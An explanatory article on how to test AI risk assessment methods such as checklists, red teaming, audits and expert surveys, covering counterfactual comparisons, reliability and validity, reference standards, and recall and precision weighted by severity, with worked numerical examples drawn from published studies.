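# Testing AI Risk Assessment Methods Against Controlled Comparisons

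## What it means to test a risk assessment method

A risk assessment method is a repeatable procedure for identifying what could go wrong with an AI system, or for estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. AI companies use such methods when they decide whether to release a model, and some laws require them. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires assessments of the impact on fundamental rights for certain high-risk systems. Testing a method means finding out whether the people who use it find more real hazards, give better estimates or make better decisions than they would have with another method, or with none.

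Most specialists agree that AI companies should assess risks, but there is much less evidence about which assessments work. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% of whom agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should assess risks before they deploy a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributing experts, describes the evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management as limited. Older safety fields have a similar gap. Several industries rely on numerical risk analysis, but *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reports comparatively little research on whether its results are valid.

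### The kinds of method

Hazard analysis comes from safety engineering. Engineers search a design in a fixed order for hazards, which are conditions or behaviours of a system that could lead to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes several variants. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of the system to identify possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what would follow from it. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team breaks the system into elements and asks how each can fail. Impact assessment questionnaires are less technical. A developer or public body answers set questions about whom a system could affect, and how.

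Other methods require a working model. In red teaming, people or automated systems attack the model as an adversary would, to expose its weaknesses. A model audit is a formal review, by insiders or outsiders, of a model's performance and impacts or of its developer's compliance with standards. Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of scored tasks that let developers compare models. They measure what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues warn against treating that as a measure of risk. Skill at writing attack code, for instance, is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only vetted customers can use.

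Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical estimates. In its best-known form, the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds and see anonymous feedback between rounds. Quantitative risk models break a harmful scenario into steps, assign a number to each and combine the numbers. Suppose an attacker tries to break into a hospital's network in one year out of five, one attempt in ten succeeds with an AI system's help, and half of the successful break-ins interrupt treatment. The model then gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 interruptions per year, or one per century. Modellers often take the numbers for the steps from benchmark scores or elicited judgements, so errors in either can carry over into the model's results.

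### Three tasks that need different tests

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, divides risk assessment into identification (finding hazards), analysis (estimating their likelihood and severity) and evaluation (helping someone decide what to do). Koessler and Schuett sort techniques along these lines, putting lists and taxonomies of risks under identification, the Delphi method under analysis, and the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against consequence, under evaluation.

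To test how well people find hazards with a method, a researcher needs a case whose hazards are at least partly known, and can then count how many the assessors found and missed. To test estimates, the researcher must compare them with events that did or did not happen, or with a measured quantity. To test whether a method improves decisions, the researcher must check whether assessors who use it stop more dangerous releases, or delay fewer harmless ones, than assessors who don't.

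A method's success at one task does not show that it will succeed at another. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) reject the claim that quantitative risk assessment of industrial plants and other safety-critical systems produces overall risk figures accurate enough to base decisions on. They leave open the weaker claim that doing the calculations still makes systems safer, perhaps because engineers learn which scenarios matter most or where they lack data. Practitioners believe this, but Rae and colleagues found no controlled study that had tested it.

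The accuracy an estimate needs also depends on the decision. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that may show a dangerous fault at most once per million flight hours. If engineers estimate 0.8 faults per million hours, an underestimate of more than 0.2 would let an unsafe system pass. If they estimate 0.001, the decision to pass the system would be correct even if the true rate were a hundred times higher.

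*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops convened by the European Commission's AI Office, suggests measuring an evaluation's effectiveness by the information it gives about the risk. This measure is sensible for finding and estimating risks but incomplete for deciding what to do about them, because managers can receive excellent information and still release the model. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to set up processes to ensure that assessment results affect decisions.

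### Why a before-and-after impression cannot show an effect

Suppose a team is about to release a customer-service agent. On Monday, the engineers list every hazard they can think of and find 8. On Thursday, they review the same system with a new checklist, and the list grows to 12. The checklist appears to have helped them find 4 more hazards, and the whole team would probably recommend it.

But by Thursday the engineers had also had three more days to think and a second look at the system. Had they simply repeated Monday's exercise, they might have found 11. The effect of the checklist is the difference between the result with it and the result the same team would have had on the same day without it:

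effect = 12 − 11 = 1, whereas the before-and-after comparison gives 12 − 8 = 4.

Nobody can observe the 11, because the team used the checklist on Thursday and there is no record of what they would have found that day without it. The number could equally be 13, which would mean the checklist distracted them and made them miss a hazard. The engineers don't know the number either. A researcher can only estimate it from other teams or occasions that resemble this one in everything but the checklist. What those teams do instead (nothing, their usual practice, a placebo task or a rival method) is the comparison condition.

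A study of a recent AI tool has the same limitation. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a system that matches an AI product with past incidents that could recur in it. In the study, 21 students and researchers diagrammed how they would assess a product's risks, explored the incidents and scenarios the system offered, and then revised their diagrams if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 survey dimensions, including completeness, rigour and confidence. But they were rating their own work, and they had spent much of a session of up to two hours thinking about one product's risks. Tang and colleagues state that the study had no control condition and does not isolate the effect of their recommender. A second group that spent the same time reading incidents in an ordinary database would have shown how much of the improvement depended on the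 tool.

### Effectiveness, usability, reliability and validity

A method's effectiveness is the difference it makes to a stated outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, use the word in much the same causal sense, and their example shows why the outcome has to be stated. Developers may adopt a protocol for documenting datasets to make their work more transparent, reduce misuse of the data and hold dataset creators accountable. The protocol could achieve any one of these aims and fail at the others.

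Perceived effectiveness is how well users or experts believe a method works, and it is what the invented team and the RiskLens participants could report. Usability is how easily people can carry out a method. Most of the published evaluations that Berman and colleagues reviewed concentrated on usability, which matters because people can't benefit from a method they can't follow. But a tool can be "usable but useless", a phrase the review takes from research on human–computer interaction. For example, developers may fill in a clear ten-minute questionnaire and then change nothing. Berman and colleagues also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal experimental conditions. Firms with deadlines and several teams rarely provide those conditions.

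Reliability is how far assessors, or repeated assessments, agree about the same case. Validity is how well an assessment measures what its users intend it to measure. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on quantitative risk assessment, Aven (2012) applies both criteria to the analysts, experts and procedures together, treating them as a measuring instrument. Aven found that risk assessments do not in general meet either criterion, although some do under certain conditions.

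### What agreement and disagreement can show

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, compare estimating a risk with guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If one person guesses 100 and another guesses 400, we know without opening the jar that at least one of them is off by 150 or more, because the guesses are 300 apart.

The same reasoning applies to real assessments. Rae and colleagues describe exercises in which several teams received the same data about an industrial plant and each estimated the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release, using techniques of their choice. Their estimates often differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in the most extreme case by a factor of a million. In that case, at least one team was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, whatever the true figure.

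Agreement among assessors does not guarantee that they are right. If the jar has a false bottom, ten people may all guess 320 when it holds 250. AI risk assessors can also share an error, because many draw on the same public databases of AI incidents. Ziosi and colleagues caution that these databases depend largely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity over those that were most probable or most severe. Assessors who learned from the same skewed record could all produce the same wrong ranking of risks. A reliability study can therefore refute a claim of accuracy but not confirm it. Rae and Alexander add that consulting experts, consulting several of them and combining their answers by a formal technique all raise people's confidence in an assessment, whether or not its validity rises as much.

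Disagreement between assessors is evidence of error only when they are answering the same question and it has one right answer. Two teams that list different hazards may both be right, and a company would benefit from pooling their lists. Rae and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can learn something useful about a system from each of several risk models, even when the models produce very different totals.

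### Why the question is hard for AI

Serious harms are rare, so there is little to check an estimate against. Rae and colleagues observe that when assessors predict one accident in a million years of operation, forty years without an accident are negligible evidence that they were right. The chance of forty accident-free years would be 99.996% if the prediction were correct, and still about 96% (0.999⁴⁰) if the true rate were one accident in a thousand years, a thousand times worse than predicted. The difficulty extends beyond catastrophes. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build AI agents, reports that 10 of its 35 participants struggled to assess the risks of their products, in particular to define and collect the ground truth they needed.

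AI systems also change faster than researchers can collect outcomes. Bengio and colleagues write that the capabilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month. The types of products change too. Among the new AI products that Tang and colleagues collected, autonomous agents made up 1% of those launched from May 2023 to October 2024 and 18% of those launched from November 2024 to June 2026. A two-year trial of a checklist could therefore produce a precise answer about systems that few people still use. Medicine has a slower version of this problem. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every clinical prediction model has an expiry date, usually an implicit one, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change.

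The most awkward difficulty is that a successful assessment may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop in blood pressure. In a hypothetical example, the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 40 who would have deteriorated. The records then show a predicted rate of 40% and an observed rate of 10%, so a correct model appears to have overstated the risk fourfold.

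The same thing happens when an assessor warns that an AI agent might delete customer records and the company removes the agent's permission to delete anything. No records disappear, but none would have disappeared if the warning had been baseless either. Simply counting warnings against incidents therefore makes assessors look worse when people follow their advice. It also makes worthless methods look better, since a company that uses a useless questionnaire and has an uneventful year ends up with the same clean record.

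The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the year 2000 bug, the fear that programs which stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Organisations spent billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. An article in Communications of the ACM called the effort a success story and argued that serious social disruption could have occurred without the progress of the final months. Sceptics concluded that most of the money had been wasted. Their best argument was that places that had repaired little also had few failures. This comparison was rough, because those places may have depended less on computers or may have run software that others had already fixed.

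## How AI risk assessment methods are judged at present

The harms that an assessment should prevent are rare and hard to count, so the people who develop assessment methods usually ask users whether a method was clear and helpful, or ask experts whether it should work. Researchers have run only a few controlled experiments on hazard-finding tools.

### What published evaluations measure

Berman and colleagues give the most detailed account of current practice in their study of how researchers evaluate "responsible AI" tools. These tools help people find and address ethical problems in an AI system. They include checklists, workshop guides, documentation templates and software that tests a model for bias. The category is wider than risk assessment, but it includes algorithmic impact assessments and auditing tools.

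Between October and December 2022, the team collected 243 tools from earlier reviews and from a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, a large database of computing research. They removed 98 of them. Among these were 35 algorithms or mathematical definitions too narrow for a developer to use directly, 17 statements of high-level principle, and 5 tools that were obsolete or had vanished from the internet. From the remaining 145 they picked 27, aiming for variety in the type of tool, the stage of development it served and the kind of organisation behind it. Fifteen of the 27 came from industry, and ten were software toolkits. The team then read 37 publications about these tools and recorded how each tool had been evaluated:

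| Evaluation activity | What it involves | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop | A group tries the tool in an organised session | 9 |
| Worked example | The authors demonstrate the tool on a sample problem | 7 |
| Follow-up survey | Participants answer questions after a workshop or trial | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | The authors describe a use of the tool | 4 |
| Think-aloud interview | Participants voice their thoughts as they use the tool | 3 |
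| Standalone survey | People answer questions about the tool | 3 |
| Personal experience | The developers report on using their own tool | 3 |
| Contextual inquiry | Researchers watch and question people as they work | 2 |
| Focus group | A group discusses the tool | 2 |
| Other interviews | Researchers question users individually | 2 |

Some publications appear in several rows, so the counts add up to 42. Worked examples, case studies and personal experience make up 14 of these entries, and they show only that somebody, often the tool's developer, could apply the tool. Most of the other activities test whether people use the tool as its designers intended, and there is no row for controlled experiments.

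The settings also differed from ordinary work. In four publications, the evaluators recruited only within the large technology firm that employed them. Four publications, including one of those, describe recruiting mainly computer science students. Participants often practised on public datasets, such as records from the 1994 US census, and usually worked alone. In one study, the researchers told each participant to act as the team's decision-maker and supplied a notebook of analysis by an imaginary colleague. This made the session manageable but removed the discussions and disagreements that help determine whether a real team acts on a finding.

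Four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly, and only two of these studied it. One examined the "initial effectiveness" of Value Cards, a set of teaching materials about fairness, in a classroom. The other examined the initial effectiveness of a guide to evaluating models in groups, using pilot workshops. A third publication, about a scenario game for designers called Judgment Call, asserted that the game's impact on society comes from how effectively it helps people explore ethical questions. The fourth, on a toolkit for community groups that want to challenge government use of AI, pointed out that user study measures capture only part of what makes such a project succeed.

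Berman and colleagues chose their sample for breadth, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They also read only public documents in English. A company may have tested its tools more rigorously without publishing the results, but unpublished results can't help an outsider decide which tool to adopt.

### Later reviews

A larger review had similar results. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked whether the creators of 226 tools had validated them in any way before publication. The review found some evidence of validation for 82 tools (36.3%). It gives the number of unvalidated tools as 151, but its percentage for them, 63.7%, corresponds to 144.

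Kuehnert and colleagues reached 36.3% by counting usability and effectiveness together and accepting hypothetical case studies and tests of whether a tool's code ran, so the figure is not evidence of progress since Berman and colleagues found a handful of effectiveness studies. The two reviews also classify the same paper differently. Kuehnert and colleagues give *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes a standard form for describing training data, as an example of validation by a real-world pilot, while Berman and colleagues list it among the publications whose authors reported their own experience of using the tool.

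The newer review also leaves some doubt about how consistently its authors applied the label. Two of them independently classified a small subset of the tools and compared their answers. They report high agreement on which stage of development a tool addressed (0.88, where 1 is perfect) and whose work it concerned (0.82), but they give no agreement figure for whether a tool had been validated.

Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that some creators may have seen no need for validation because they had consulted experts or affected groups while building their tools. Consultation can improve a design, but it does not show how many hazards the finished tool helps people find. Newer evaluations are not clearly better. The 2026 evaluation of RiskLens still relied on participants' ratings of their own plans.

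### Assessments built on subjective answers

Opinion also enters earlier, because many assessment methods consist of questions for people to answer. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, mapped 16 frameworks that governments, companies and other organisations had published by November 2022. Three gave only general guidance. The other 13 set out procedures, all of which were some form of questionnaire or checklist. Seven were published as reports, two as spreadsheets, two as templates and two as interactive websites.

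The websites, run by the European Commission and the Canadian government, calculate results automatically. The Canadian tool converts the answers into scores for risk and mitigation, and then into an overall impact level. The calculation is the same for everyone, but a developer who underestimates a danger will get a score that understates the risk. Other questions depend almost entirely on the assessor's judgment. A framework from the Australian state of New South Wales includes the question "Are there any residual risks?", which two careful people could answer differently about the same system.

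Xia and colleagues conclude that relying on subjective answers can bias the results, and they recommend adding objective tools and techniques. They examined how the frameworks are designed but did not compare completed assessments, so they could not say how large the bias is or whether it usually makes systems look safer or more dangerous. They also note that it is unclear how well the frameworks assess and reduce risk. If a developer evaluates a questionnaire that relies on subjective answers by asking its users whether it helped, the risk assessment and the evidence for the questionnaire both depend on the same people's judgement.

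### What expert ratings can and cannot show

Another approach is to ask specialists who did not build a method to rate it. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures that AI companies could take. Several of the measures are forms of risk assessment, including audits by outsiders and assessments before a model's release. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seventy-six (25%) completed the survey. The researchers excluded the answers of another 29 who started but did not finish.

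The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

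Three measures did especially well on both questions. Depending on the kind of risk, 70–91% of experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be, and 62–87% agreed that independent audits before release would be. Almost two-thirds included independent audits in the ten measures they chose.

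These percentages show how many experts agree that a measure is effective, but not how much they expect it to reduce the risk. If all 76 experts believe that one measure would cut a risk by 2%, and count that as effective, it receives 100% agreement. If 50 of them believe that a second measure would halve the risk and the other 26 believe it would do nothing, it receives only 66% agreement, although the average expected reduction is 33%. A rating of "agree" also cannot be checked against later events, as a numerical estimate of risk can.

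Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions helped the experts concentrate on the merits of each measure, but excluded much of what determines whether it works in practice. Poor implementation is common enough that Ziosi and colleagues' catalogue of open problems in AI risk management has a separate category for implementation failures that occur even where experts agree on what to do. Several survey participants objected that their ratings depended on large "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have overestimated the measures' practical impact.

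The choice of measures and experts probably raised the ratings too. One criterion for listing a measure was that experts had already recommended it for similar risks, so broad approval from other experts is unsurprising. People from industry, who might know most about the practical obstacles, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. The main results also pool the ratings of all 76 experts for every kind of risk. Only about 12 specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so most ratings of measures against those threats came from specialists in other areas.

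Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the figure counts everyone who did not select "not feasible". Only 24 experts commented on feasibility, and some of them were sceptical, particularly about attempts to forecast a model's risks before training it.

Surveys like this are still useful for deciding what to test first. The experts wrote about 120 pages of comments, including some testable hypotheses. For example, several said that the value of a risk assessment before release depends heavily on who carries it out, because a company's own staff have an interest in releasing the model. A researcher could test this by giving the same system to internal and independent assessors and comparing the faults they find. Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence, including data on incident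 rates, costs and safety outcomes.

### Gaps identified by the International AI Safety Reports

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described existing evaluations of general-purpose AI as mainly spot checks, which test a model in a limited set of situations. It warned that spot checks can miss, overstate or understate hazards because test conditions differ from real use.

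In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give more detail about both validity and reliability. On validity, they write that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they are meant to. In multiple-choice tests, for instance, a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a shortcut. They also describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

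The 2026 report cites research that casts doubt on whether red teaming gives reproducible results. Two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model if they differ in their members, their instructions or the number of rounds of attack they attempt, or if the model can use different tools. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since testers with little time or access often miss faults.

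There is even less evidence about whole systems of risk management. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, setting out how they would assess their most capable models and what they would do if a model became too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how effective these frameworks are. No standardised external audits exist to check whether companies follow them, and there is no established way to validate a company's decision, before releasing a model, that its risk is acceptable. New legal requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California were too recent for Bengio and colleagues to judge the effects in detail.

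Some wording in the 2026 report shows how much of the field's knowledge is still opinion. For example, the report states that risk analysis is "often considered" more likely to identify risks when it includes independent review and people from several disciplines. That may well be true, and a trial could test it.

### When belief and measurement disagree

People with direct experience of a tool can be badly wrong about whether it helps, as a trial of software developers showed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the trial in July 2025. It did not concern risk assessment, but it measured both what users believed about a tool and the tool's actual effect.

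Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw determined whether the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

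A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from roughly 2% to 39% longer, but the developers' estimate was far outside it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were no more accurate, having predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' mistake is understandable because they did each task only once, with or without AI, and so had no direct comparison. People who judge a risk assessment method have the same problem and usually less information. A developer can time a task, but someone who has completed a hazard checklist cannot see which hazards they still missed. The trial shows that experienced users and outside experts can agree on an effect and all be wrong about its direction, although one trial with 16 people in another kind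 of work does not show that users of risk assessment methods are generally wrong.

The slowdown result is out of date because AI coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers an estimated 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR believed these figures understated the benefit because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. METR concluded that the data were weak evidence and decided to change its experimental design.

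The developers' estimate that AI saved them 20% of their time was wrong by 39 percentage points in early 2025, although the same estimate may have been nearly right for the returning developers a few months later. The estimate would have sounded equally convincing both times, and METR could tell the difference only because it assigned tasks at random.

### The case for usability studies

Usability studies are worthwhile because a method that nobody can use cannot be effective. Berman and colleagues accept this and describe such studies as a valuable part of developing a tool. The studies are cheap enough for small teams and can expose serious failures. In one that the review covers, almost half of the participants, relying only on the tool, could not correctly explain what a model did, so a trial of the tool's effect on company decisions would have been premature.

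A simple calculation shows how much usability can contribute. Suppose that teams who follow a checklist properly find 5 more hazards than they would have found otherwise, and that teams who don't follow it properly gain nothing. Then:

average gain per team = share of teams that follow it properly × 5.

Suppose a checklist helps teams find an average of 5 more hazards, but only if they follow it. If 10% of teams follow it, the average gain across all teams is 0.5 hazards. If a clearer layout raises that share to 60%, the gain rises to 3. But if the checklist adds no hazards even when teams follow it perfectly, the gain is 0 whatever the layout. A usability study estimates only the share of teams that follow the checklist.

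Making a tool easier to use can also make it less effective. Many responsible AI tools are meant to interrupt developers' habits and make them consider people they would otherwise overlook, so some of the effort these tools demand may be what makes them work. Yet evaluators often judge them by how smoothly they fit into existing routines. Berman and colleagues also cite a warning that people may rely too heavily on a tool because it is easy to use. Another publication they reviewed compared an automated tool with an interactive one and reported that automation made users more efficient but might leave them with a poorer understanding, because they explored less. A rating for speed or convenience would favour the automated tool even if its users learned less about the model's faults.

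## Choosing the outcome and the reference standard

Before comparing two risk assessment methods, researchers must decide what would count as better performance. The outcomes that matter most, such as injuries avoided, may take years to observe. Quicker measures, such as the number of hazards listed, are available within an hour but are only loosely related to safety.

### A ladder of outcomes

The weakest of the possible outcomes are the time people spend on an assessment and how actively they take part. These figures show how much effort a method takes. Gilmore and Rowbottom's *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021) reports 29.5 hours of staff time for an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre, and cites an analysis of radiosurgery that took 258 hours. But people may spend longer on a method because it makes them think or because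 its forms are confusing. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), the participants who used the slowest of three techniques also found the largest share of the hazards. Engagement is also easy to inflate, since a manager can schedule longer meetings.

The number of hazards listed measures how much material a method produces, but it depends on how finely people divide their lists. Published analyses of radiosurgery list from 86 to 409 possible failures. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team entered "undeliverable treatment plan" as one failure, although several errors could cause it. Another team could have listed each error separately and appeared more thorough without knowing anything more. If researchers reward long lists, assessors have a reason to split entries this way.

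A better outcome is the number of correct hazards each assessor lists. A hazard is correct if it also appears in a reference standard, which is the best available record of the truth. This outcome shows whether a method helps people notice real dangers. Assessors can still raise their score by listing everything they can think of, so researchers must also measure what share of each list is wrong.

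The next outcome is the accuracy of estimates, which shows whether assessors know which hazards are likely or severe. It can mislead when the record of events is incomplete. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied teams at two English hospitals that had scored the ways treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, but their scores had little relation to how often staff had reported similar incidents. The teams may still have been closer to the truth than the reports. In an earlier comparison, hospital reporting systems had detected only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. If the same share applied here, the 22 relevant reports from three years would represent about 370 incidents, or ten a month.

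Estimates can also be gamed. Shebl and colleagues warn that teams may focus on lowering their risk scores instead of making patients safer. Even a sound scoring rule for probabilities can favour forecasters who choose easy questions.

A changed decision, such as a postponed release, shows that an assessment influenced somebody with authority, but the change may be trivial. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined what companies told investors about AI risks, in filings with the US securities regulator, before and after incidents that involved their systems. In 845 cases, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk both times. Companies edited the passage in 54% of the 845 cases, but only 2.7% of the 845 had new text that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. A researcher who counted every edit as a response would have greatly overstated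 the effect of the incidents. A change can also be wrong. Managers who delay every release will delay safe ones as well as dangerous ones, so researchers should count how many decisions were correct rather than how many changed.

At the top of the ladder are fewer or milder incidents, which are the purpose of the whole exercise. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

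recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations a year, 50 per million cause harm, and staff record 40% of these cases. The company's log contains 20 incidents. After the company adopts a new assessment method, use doubles to 2 million conversations a year, the rate of harm falls to 25 per million, and staff record 60% of cases. The log now contains 30 incidents, even though the rate of harm has halved. If researchers had assigned the method to companies at random, growth in use would have been similar in both groups on average. But random assignment would not remove the difference in recording if the method taught staff to recognise incidents.

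A company can also improve its record by discouraging reports. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on aviation data, cites interviews in which pilots in Greece gave fear of blame and career worries as reasons for not reporting incidents.

*A Multi-Perspective Approach*, a paper on usability testing, argues that an evaluation method is effective only if it improves the system. Few trials of AI risk assessment could detect such an improvement directly. If 1 product in 100 causes a serious incident each year, researchers running a one-year trial with 100 products per group would expect one incident without the method and, even if the method halved the risk, 0.5 with it. They should therefore choose the outcome closest to an actual improvement for which they will have enough cases, and also record earlier outcomes, such as the hazards people list and the decisions the company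 makes. For example, if a method improves the lists but not the decisions, the problem lies in how findings reach managers.

### Recall, precision and severity

Suppose a reference standard contains 20 hazards, 4 of them severe. Two groups assess the same system, one with method A and one with method B. Recall is the share of the reference hazards that a group finds, and precision is the share of its listed items that are correct. For weighted recall, each severe hazard has a weight of 5 and each of the other 16 has a weight of 1, so the total weight is 36.

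| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 30 | 15 |
| Reference hazards matched | 12 | 10 |
| Recall | 12/20 = 0.60 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Precision | 12/30 = 0.40 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| Severe hazards found | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Other hazards found | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Weighted recall | 16/36 = 0.44 | 26/36 = 0.72 |

Method A has the better recall, but its users also listed 18 items that matched nothing, and somebody would have to investigate each one. Such low precision is realistic. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two ways of finding security threats, and their average precision was 0.43 and 0.40.

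Weighting hazards by severity reverses the ranking on recall, because the users of method A missed three of the four severe hazards. Researchers should check how much such a result depends on their choice of weights. If a severe hazard counts *w* and an ordinary one counts 1, method A scores *w* + 11 and method B scores 4*w* + 6, so B scores higher whenever *w* is greater than 5/3. Anyone who thinks a severe hazard is at least twice as important as an ordinary one will therefore prefer B.

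A weight of 5 means that missing one severe hazard is as bad as missing five ordinary ones. The severity scores that assessors commonly use, from 1 to 10, can't be read this way because they only rank hazards. Shebl and colleagues criticise failure mode and effects analysis for ignoring this. Its users multiply scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection to get a "risk priority number". A failure with scores of 3, 8 and 8 gets 192, and so does a far more severe one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity score by one point adds 64 to the first total but only 24 to the second. Researchers who need weights should therefore ask people directly how many missed ordinary hazards would be as bad as one missed severe hazard.

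### Four sources of a reference standard

Researchers can ask an independent panel of experts to list the hazards, preferably giving it more time and information than the assessors will have. A panel can include dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, but its list depends on who takes part. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 health professionals from outside the two hospital teams to review the teams' analysis, and only three replied. One named important omissions, such as checking for allergies, and the other two named none. The list also depends on the panel's method, because members who use method A will tend to include the hazards that method A helps people find.

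Researchers who plant faults in a system know which ones auditors should find. They might train a model to give unsafe advice in one narrow situation, then see whether auditors discover it. If they also include systems without planted faults, they can measure both sensitivity and specificity. But they can plant only faults they can imagine and build, which may be easier to spot than faults that arise by accident. They cannot plant outcomes such as a gradual effect on employment. Auditors may also discover a genuine fault that nobody planted, and unless someone checks it, the researchers will count it as a false alarm.

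An easier option is to pool the findings of all the groups in the trial and use the combined list as the reference. This list leaves out every hazard that all the groups missed, which makes recall look too high. If the groups together find 40 of a system's 80 hazards, a group that found 20 gets a recall of 0.50 instead of 0.25. The comparison between methods can still be valid, because the error doubles every group's recall.

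False findings are harder to deal with. *Usability Testing* (2009) describes a comparison in which several teams tested the same product and reported 340 problems, 60% of which only one team had found. Some of these may have been real problems that the other teams missed, and others may have been mistakes. If researchers add every finding to the reference list without checking it, every group gets a precision of 1. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* criticises usability research for assuming that the problems evaluators report are real.

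Incidents are the only one of the four sources that nobody has to invent or imagine. Shebl and colleagues found that the hospital teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the nine they had not foreseen were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. The teams' own colleagues had reported all these incidents in the three years before the teams met.

The radiotherapy team failed to predict 13 of 38 incidents, but six of these were delays and three concerned appointment times. People thinking about the dangers of radiation may not regard a late appointment as a hazard. Researchers should therefore decide which kinds of harm an assessment has to cover before they count what it missed.

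### Incident records as a test

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers and researchers name with recorded AI incidents. For developers, they used model cards, documents that describe a model's uses and limits, from the website Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, though about 85% of these sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The rest yielded 37,401 mentions of risks, which the team condensed into a catalogue of 2,863 distinct ones. For researchers, they used the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The incidents were 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. They sorted everything into seven categories and compared the shares, counting all 37,401 of the developers'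 mentions. Four of the categories show the main differences:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers focused on discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and on system failures (37% compared with 24%). Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use, especially fraud and manipulation.

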